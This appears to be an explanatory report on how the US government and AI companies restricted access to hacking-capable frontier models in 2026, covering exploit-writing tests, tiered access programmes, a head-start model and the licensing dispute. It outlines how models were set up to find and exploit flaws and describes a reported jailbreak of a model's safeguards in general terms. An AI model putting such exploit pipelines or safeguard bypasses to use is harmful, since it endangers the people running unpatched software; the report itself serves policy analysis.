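# Government control over who may use AI models with advanced hacking abilities

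## What is being restricted, and the argument for restricting it

A cyber-capable frontier model is one of the most advanced AI models of its time, able to find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. In 2026 governments began using access restrictions, which are formal orders or requests that limit which people and organisations may use such models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forbade the AI company Anthropic to provide two models to any foreign person without a licence, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone. Public access to one of them returned after 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

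Before governments stepped in, Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to limit access to their strongest models so that defenders would have them before attackers did. This is also the main argument for government control, though it may not always hold.

### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, repairing it

All large programs contain mistakes. A vulnerability is a mistake that an outsider can use to crash the program, read its data or take over the machine it runs on. A vulnerability that the developer does not know about is called a zero-day, because the developer has had zero days to repair it. An exploit is code or a sequence of inputs that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's goal. A patch is the developer's repair, and it protects a machine only after someone installs it. An N-day is a vulnerability with a published patch that many machines still lack.

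Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. Someone reading a program's code may notice a line that could corrupt the computer's memory without knowing how to corrupt it in the precise way that gives an attacker control. Until recently both skills were scarce. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff got a model to do both. They put a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection and gave the model roughly one paragraph of instruction, which essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported no flaw or described one and provided a demonstration attack. The staff first had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold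 something interesting, then assigned different files to different copies of the model so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and mattered.

A thousand runs of this kind on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video playback library that much software uses, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

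Most of these steps are the same for a defender, who must locate a flaw and understand what triggers it before repairing it. Defenders often write an exploit as well, to prove that the flaw is real, show how serious it is and later test the patch. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and write that the same improvements made the model better at patching. A developer therefore cannot easily remove a model's ability to attack while keeping its ability to defend. The work differs only after the exploit succeeds, when an attacker can strike immediately but a defender must still build a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it.

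### What a state can control, and how it can sort users

A government can restrict who uses a model's hacking abilities by controlling the model's weights, remote access to the model, or its outputs.

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Controlling the weights means preventing theft, export or publication of the file. This has to work the first time, because once a developer publishes an open-weight model, which anyone may download, no one can withdraw it.

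Remote access means sending prompts to a model that stays on its developer's or a cloud company's servers, and receiving its answers. It is the easiest of the three to reverse, because the provider can cut off any account on any day. It also fits awkwardly under export-control law, which was developed for things that cross borders. As Rasser notes, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends prompts to a model on American servers.

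Control of outputs gives people access to a model but withholds some of its answers. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the traffic. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration exploit for an already published flaw, but the same model wrote it for a vetted security worker. It then refused that worker's request to try the exploit on a live target, a request that a variant called GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted. OpenAI said that it had mainly trained the variant to be more permissive, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Two people can therefore get very different capabilities from nearly the same model. The weakness of this method is the jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the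 safeguards. A reported jailbreak led to the American order of June 2026.

Whichever of these it controls, the state needs a way to tell users apart. The Commerce Department chose to sort them by nationality. That rule is simple to write but hard to apply to an online service, and it would have shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees. Nationality is also a poor guide to what a person intends to do. Vetting by identity, where applicants must prove who they are and what work they need access for, is a better guide to intent but takes staff and time for every applicant. Sorting by sector admits organisations that run or maintain things such as power grids, hospitals or widely used software, but excludes small firms and independent researchers, however honest they are. Real schemes combine these methods, as the companies' own programmes did from the start.

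### How the companies rationed access first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available and would instead offer it through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Besides Anthropic, the launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Organisations given access to a restricted model before the general public, or instead of it, are called trusted partners.

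Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, on 2 June. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the newly covered industries. Organisations qualify if a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimates that for most of them such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access.

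Access also depended partly on nationality. Anthropic did not serve China or Russia, and since September 2025 it had refused companies majority-owned from countries it did not serve, wherever those companies operated. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, points out that these rules shut out Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky before Mythos existed. Independent researchers who hunt flaws for bounties did not get the model either.

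OpenAI was less restrictive. Its programme, Daybreak, began in May 2026 with three levels of access, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* contrasts with the tight restrictions on Mythos. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Participants included Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk. In August OpenAI reorganised the vetted levels into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for specialists who write exploits and test live systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model reserved for the Red tier, completed 95.0% of the company's own set of advanced hacking requests, while the general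 model completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access. Both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI checks identity, requires a legal attestation, monitors use, and since September has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key.

The two approaches have since moved closer together. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a three-tier programme that security teams can apply to join. It covers newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1, and the Glasswing members were moved into one of its tiers. By then the companies no longer chose their partners alone. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had described them as a new centre of power in the security industry. A month later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that both partner lists now needed government approval.

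### What Mythos Preview could do in tests

The case for restriction depends on Mythos Preview being much better than earlier models, and the clearest improvement was in writing exploits. In an earlier Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time, turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and counted 181 working exploits, plus 29 attempts that got most of the way to one. The target was a test copy of the engine without the browser's outer layers of protection, so these exploits would not have been enough to break into a Firefox user's computer.

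In another internal test, Anthropic ran its models against about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 caused one crash at the third step and none higher. Mythos Preview reached the top step, complete control of the program, on ten separate, fully patched targets.

These figures come from the model's developer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published an independent assessment in April, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also attacked a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover that the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the task in 3 of 10 attempts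 and completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside them, but the institute could not say whether the model could successfully attack well-defended ones.

In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. It also estimated that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could do reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months up to February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, but the margin is uncertain because the test had only six tasks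 of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. But in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI is much less confident that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. Glasswing partners reported a very large number of flaws, but they had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same ones.

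### The head-start argument

Anthropic says Glasswing gives defenders "a head start", meaning that admitted defenders get a capability before attackers get an equal one. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run, as they did with fuzzers, automated testing tools that once raised similar fears and are now standard in software security. They worry about the transition, when attackers could benefit first if developers release such models carelessly.

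*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the idea as a game. A developer first commits to a release schedule. A defender and an attacker then compete over each software flaw, taking one action per round. An action's chance of success depends on the AI model the player has. The defender must detect the flaw, then build, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker only has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, and once a patch is out, can instead work backwards from it. Each use of the exploit does damage in proportion to the share of machines still unprotected.

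The defender in this game benefits from having a better model than the attacker. If both receive the better model on the same day, the attacker still wins races because its path is shorter, and the defender can end up worse off than before. Withholding the model from both leaves them where they were. Releasing it to the defender first came out best under the authors' estimates of real models' abilities, which they drew from a panel of language models. This result depends on the game's assumptions that there is one defender, who either has the model or does not, and that the attacker stays a generation behind throughout the early-release period. In reality, there are thousands of defenders, most of them without access, and the attacker may catch up before the period ends.

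Applied to that world, the argument needs four premises:

1. The model adds to what attackers can already do.
2. The developer or the state can keep attackers away from it.
3. Repairs made by the admitted defenders also protect those left out.
4. The head start lasts longer than the repair work.

**Does the model add to what attackers can do?** A good deal of evidence suggests that flaws were already easy to find. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the security start-up AISLE that small open models could recognise several of the flaws in Anthropic's showcase. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that AI-assisted bug hunting predates Mythos and depends heavily on the software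 built around the model. As of February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview appeared, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that AI had mostly sped up familiar kinds of attack, with an unknown effect on how often attacks happen.

The objection is weaker against exploit writing, where the measured jump was large. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability concerned Anthropic most, more than skill at finding flaws. The premise looks sound for exploit writing but doubtful for finding flaws, and a restriction that treats the two alike will deny defenders some help that attackers can get elsewhere.

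Attackers become harder to keep out as more organisations are given access, because each brings its own employees, contractors and passwords. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks, and Anthropic now thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools. Unauthorised users may already have reached Mythos through a third-party contractor, according to headlines gathered by the news aggregator FeedBagel, though the headlines do not establish what those users did with it. A more basic problem is that attackers could use a different model. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. If so, restricting access only delays attackers, for at most as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

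Repairs to shared software can also protect people who have no access to the model. When Microsoft repairs Windows, or volunteers repair the Linux kernel, every user may install the fix, including users in countries that the model's developer refuses to serve. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, and the owners of those devices did not need to be trusted partners to benefit from the fix.

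Code that only one organisation runs gets no such help. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the defensive gains go to those who can access, afford and operate the best systems. Mosk's figures are consistent with that: after the launch, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. Outsiders also received an unplanned benefit, because bounty hunters who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code shifted towards code the model had not examined. They reported 57% fewer flaws in the Glasswing firms' code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

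Patches also endanger anyone slow to install them. By comparing a program before and after the repair, an attacker can see where the flaw was. This used to take skilled people days or weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested Mythos Preview on 18 Firefox security patches. The model produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight within about twelve hours. The median wait between a fix appearing in Firefox's public source code and its release to users was 19 days. Given 21 patches to the core of Windows and no source code, the model again produced eight full exploits, at about $2,000 each. A hospital that has to wait months to update its machines could therefore be at greater risk each time someone else fixes a flaw.

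How much published patches help attackers depends on which model the attackers have. Xiao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, a public model, with its safeguards off, and it produced two exploits from the Firefox patches and none from the Windows ones. As long as attackers lack a model equal to Mythos, they gain less from published patches than one would expect from the headline numbers. Outsiders lose this protection if attackers get such a model.

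Flaws are being found much faster than they are being repaired. When Carlini and colleagues published in April, over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic itself had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had patches, according to its first progress report on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The report identifies people's capacity to check, disclose and repair flaws as the new bottleneck. It also gives reasons to expect improvement, chiefly that the usual 90-day period for repair had barely begun.

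Large companies have coped better than volunteers. Mosk finds that the Glasswing firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, despite the surge. He also finds that the share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, while the number exploited did not change. This could be because defenders got to flaws first, but it could equally be because attackers would never have used the additional flaws. His data end with the vendor's patch, so they do not show whether users installed it.

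A patch may also fail. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set AI agents against each other over real flaws. The attacking agent won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defending agent changed the code. In one round, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. The attacker kept what it had learned from earlier rounds, so this failure rate can't be applied to ordinary patches. The results still suggest that counting patches overstates how much has been repaired.

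### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how the length of the head start and the speed of repair interact. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that defenders learn of a batch of flaws on day 0, and that each flaw still open has the same chance of repair on any given day. The share repaired after *t* days is then

1 − exp(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the average repair time in days. Let *T* be 60 for admitted defenders, who have the model and the staff to use it, and 180 for excluded ones, who wait for patches to reach them.

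| Length of head start | Admitted defenders (*T* = 60) | Excluded defenders (*T* = 180) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% repaired | 15% repaired |
| 60 days | 63% | 28% |
| 120 days | 86% | 49% |
| 240 days | 98% | 74% |

With a head start of 120 days, admitted defenders have repaired about 86% of the flaws and excluded ones about 49%. The excluded group would need 360 days to reach 86%. Speeding up its repairs by cutting *T* from 180 to 90 would help it as much at 120 days as delaying attackers by doubling the head start to 240. Governments have tended to argue about the head start, though they may have more influence over *T*.

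The percentages somewhat overstate the defenders' success. If the batch holds 10,000 flaws, repairing 86% still leaves about 1,350 open, and an attacker may need only one. The formula also counts bad patches as good ones and leaves out the help that published patches give attackers.

Real data do not yet give a precise value for *T*. Only 75 of the 530 reported flaws, or 14%, had been patched. If the reports were on average two weeks old, the formula implies a *T* of roughly 92 days, and if they were a month old, nearly 200. Anthropic's progress report gives a much shorter average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, but an average taken that early can include only the repairs already finished. None of these figures includes the further wait until users install the patch.

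Anyone can make the head-start argument succeed or fail by choosing values for *T* and the number of days. Whether it holds in practice depends on how fast repairs reach people outside the programme, how soon attackers get an equal model, and whether the restriction itself slows defenders down. Answering these questions requires records of patches, attacks and rival models.

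## What the US government did in 2026

The US government began deciding who could use AI models with advanced hacking abilities before anyone had such records. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic three letters, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a model. In August officials completed a framework for future releases but did not publish it.

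The White House posted the order in full, and reporters and lawyers have quoted from the letters. Most accounts of the phone calls and meetings come from unnamed officials and people close to the companies, who had reason to blame the other side.

| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February | Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Not in dispute; Anthropic sued |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Published text |
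| 11 June | Amazon tells officials about a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Unnamed sources; details disputed |
| 12 June | Commerce requires licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic shuts both off | Letter quoted in the press; company statement |
| 26 June | Commerce lets certain US organisations use Mythos 5 | Letter quoted in the press |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers | Company statement; number from the press |
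| 30 June | Commerce withdraws its controls | Letter quoted by a law firm; company statement |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | Company announcement |
| 3 August | Framework for future models is final | White House official; no text |

### From the Pentagon dispute to the June order

The government's conflict with Anthropic began with a separate dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused, citing autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk" for military contractors, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court, as Nolan recounts in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

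People disagree about whether this quarrel influenced what happened in June. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, denied any connection, as did a White House official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites the designation as one reason it distrusts the administration's motives. The quoted passages of the June letters do not mention the Pentagon, so the suspicion is based on the history between the two sides.

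The government's relations with Anthropic had improved in the spring. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of the first officials to warn about Mythos Preview. He worked with the White House chief of staff to re-engage Anthropic and helped finish an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). In May, Trump left unsigned an earlier draft that included a 90-day review.

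### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the final version of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It gives officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides which models meet the threshold. Because the tests are classified, a developer cannot run them itself and has to ask the government whether its model meets the threshold.

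Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer could:

- ask whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although press reports often describe them as a review before public release. The government therefore gets access first, then the trusted partners, and then the public, if at all. The order doesn't limit the time between release to the partners and release to the public, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

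Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause governs only how to read that section, and a later clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, so a department that already had the power to require licences could still use it. The order also gives no one a right to enforce it in court, so a company could not sue on the basis of the clause.

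The order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. It required them only to consult the Commerce Department, and it did not mention the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had tested models since the Biden administration. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* that CAISI had recently announced new testing agreements and was then told to take the announcement down. Within two weeks, however, Commerce and CAISI had central roles.

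The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants do not interfere with each other's work, confirm that reported flaws are real, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing the patches. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The companies' own programmes tended to miss such defenders. If the measures work, they would shorten repair times for organisations outside the circle of trusted partners.

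### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave a small number of Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the government had agreed to this. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials several times and that they had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Two days later Anthropic went further and claimed explicit approval. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Administration officials replied that Anthropic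 had failed to "honor" the executive order. But the order's framework was not due until August, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow.

A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign entity with what it called direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the entity was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without being threatened.

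On 11 June Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable 5. How this came about is unclear. Two people familiar with Amazon told Fortune (2026) that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it during a call already scheduled on another subject. Axios reported that Jassy called Bessent about it. A Politico source, whom Nolan cites, said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would not discuss the details. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

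Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said that a government caller then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic did not take them down, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

This was an is-informed letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, sends these letters to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a given export, without issuing a public rule. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement also applied to deemed exports,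 which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Lutnick relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before. Lawyers doubt that either power covers remote access. A customer of Anthropic has sued.

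Lutnick said the danger was military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, and threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. He did not explain what evidence had led him to act. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic also complained that the letter lacked specifics.

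The letter's terms did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic shut them off for everyone because the requirement took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time. Its older models stayed online. A US official later told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick after reading the letter to say the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick answered that this was the goal. If the official is right, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to get a complete shutdown. No named source has confirmed the exchange.

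Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, gave the best on-the-record account at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve is-informed letters. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments.

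It is unclear from Kessler's answer what the government had tested before it acted. By most accounts, officials learned of the bypass on Thursday 11 June and the letter arrived the next afternoon, so they would have had about a day to test the bypass. The evaluation Kessler mentioned may have been earlier work on the model's general abilities. Such work would support a concern about Mythos-class models but would be little evidence of whether Fable 5's safeguards had failed.

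### How serious was the bypass?

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to give security information that its safeguards should have blocked. They disagree about how much this mattered and how Anthropic responded.

Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Another person familiar with the government's thinking said that the order would never have come if Anthropic had paused access or started on a fix. Nolan notes that, according to Semafor, officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak.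 Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised it.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. In its later tests, several weaker models found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company distinguished the bypass from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. It expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, but no tester had. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything.

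Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on the technical question. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that almost no one in the industry saw a factual basis for the action.

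This evidence is limited because Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself and gave Moussouris the report. However, the government has not published any tests showing the opposite, and its public case has relied heavily on Anthropic's attitude. On the available evidence, the bypass itself probably gave attackers little they could not get from other models.

The administration's better argument is that the bypass suggested a worse one might follow. Fable 5 was a dangerous model behind safeguards, and someone had got past part of them within days of the launch. An official without time to study the details could reasonably have worried, but that worry supports a short pause and some testing better than it supports a worldwide licence requirement with criminal penalties.

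The claim that Amodei refused to act is harder to judge. Anthropic did not withdraw the models when officials asked. A source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the issue, and another said the 90-minute demand came without explanation. The claim and the denial can both be true, since a company may decline to pull its main product at short notice and still be willing to fix it.

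On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick seeking the missing evidence. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested those models to the same standard, what would persuade it to restore access, and who would decide. The members requested answers by 26 June.

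### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, telling Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Many belonged to the Fortune 500, according to an unnamed source quoted in Reuters's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

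Lutnick cited "significant progress" and wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The government had now replaced its rule about nationality with a list of approved organizations. A foreign engineer at an American company on the list could use Mythos 5 again, while Glasswing's partners abroad could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone, so the less restricted version of the model came back before the one Anthropic had built for the public. This order makes sense if the aim was to supply known defenders first, but it fits poorly with the idea that the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was the only problem.

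Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. His letter cites three commitments by Anthropic, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may impose the licence requirement again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The firm notes that the letter does not define a breach or promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

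Anthropic also made technical changes. It sent engineers to Washington who at first hoped to show that the problem was already solved. CAISI and the NSA found the early changes insufficient and asked for more, a US official told Axios. Anthropic then worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, it is harder to explain why those safeguards justified a shutdown.

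The company also made promises that went beyond the bypass:

- Government evaluators will get early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic's own staff to help them.
- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and show them its reports on attackers before publication.
- It will set aside computing power for government research and take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse.

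It began to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could learn it. Anthropic's view of the Amazon bypass implies a low score on at least the first two criteria. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument in June, but officials would still have had to decide what score justifies a shutdown.

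In a brief public explanation on X, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks with Anthropic ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced similar pressure, but without a legal order. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. Axios, citing one unnamed source, reported the request in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) and called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

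OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says that the company was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes the roughly 20 customers as approved by the administration. If OpenAI needed that approval, the government was deciding who could use the model, rather than just being kept informed. OpenAI did not name the customers, so outsiders could not check whether the government had added or removed anyone.

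OpenAI complied but objected publicly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", and the company said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI also said the flagship version, Sol, was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's risk threshold. It conceded that the model might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools.

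CAISI then ran more tests, and officials held more meetings with OpenAI. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had approved the model's release, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and others.

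### Partner lists and an unpublished framework

By July officials had used the phrase "trusted partner" for at least three arrangements. Under the executive order, the developer and the government would choose partners together. Under the 26 June letter, the Commerce Department kept a list that it could change at any time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI shared its partners' names with the government, but it is unclear whether the government could veto them. An organisation could be a trusted partner for one model and have no access to another, and the quoted documents do not explain how to apply. CNBC reported in July that both companies' partner lists now needed government approval. The White House denied that officials choose the recipients.

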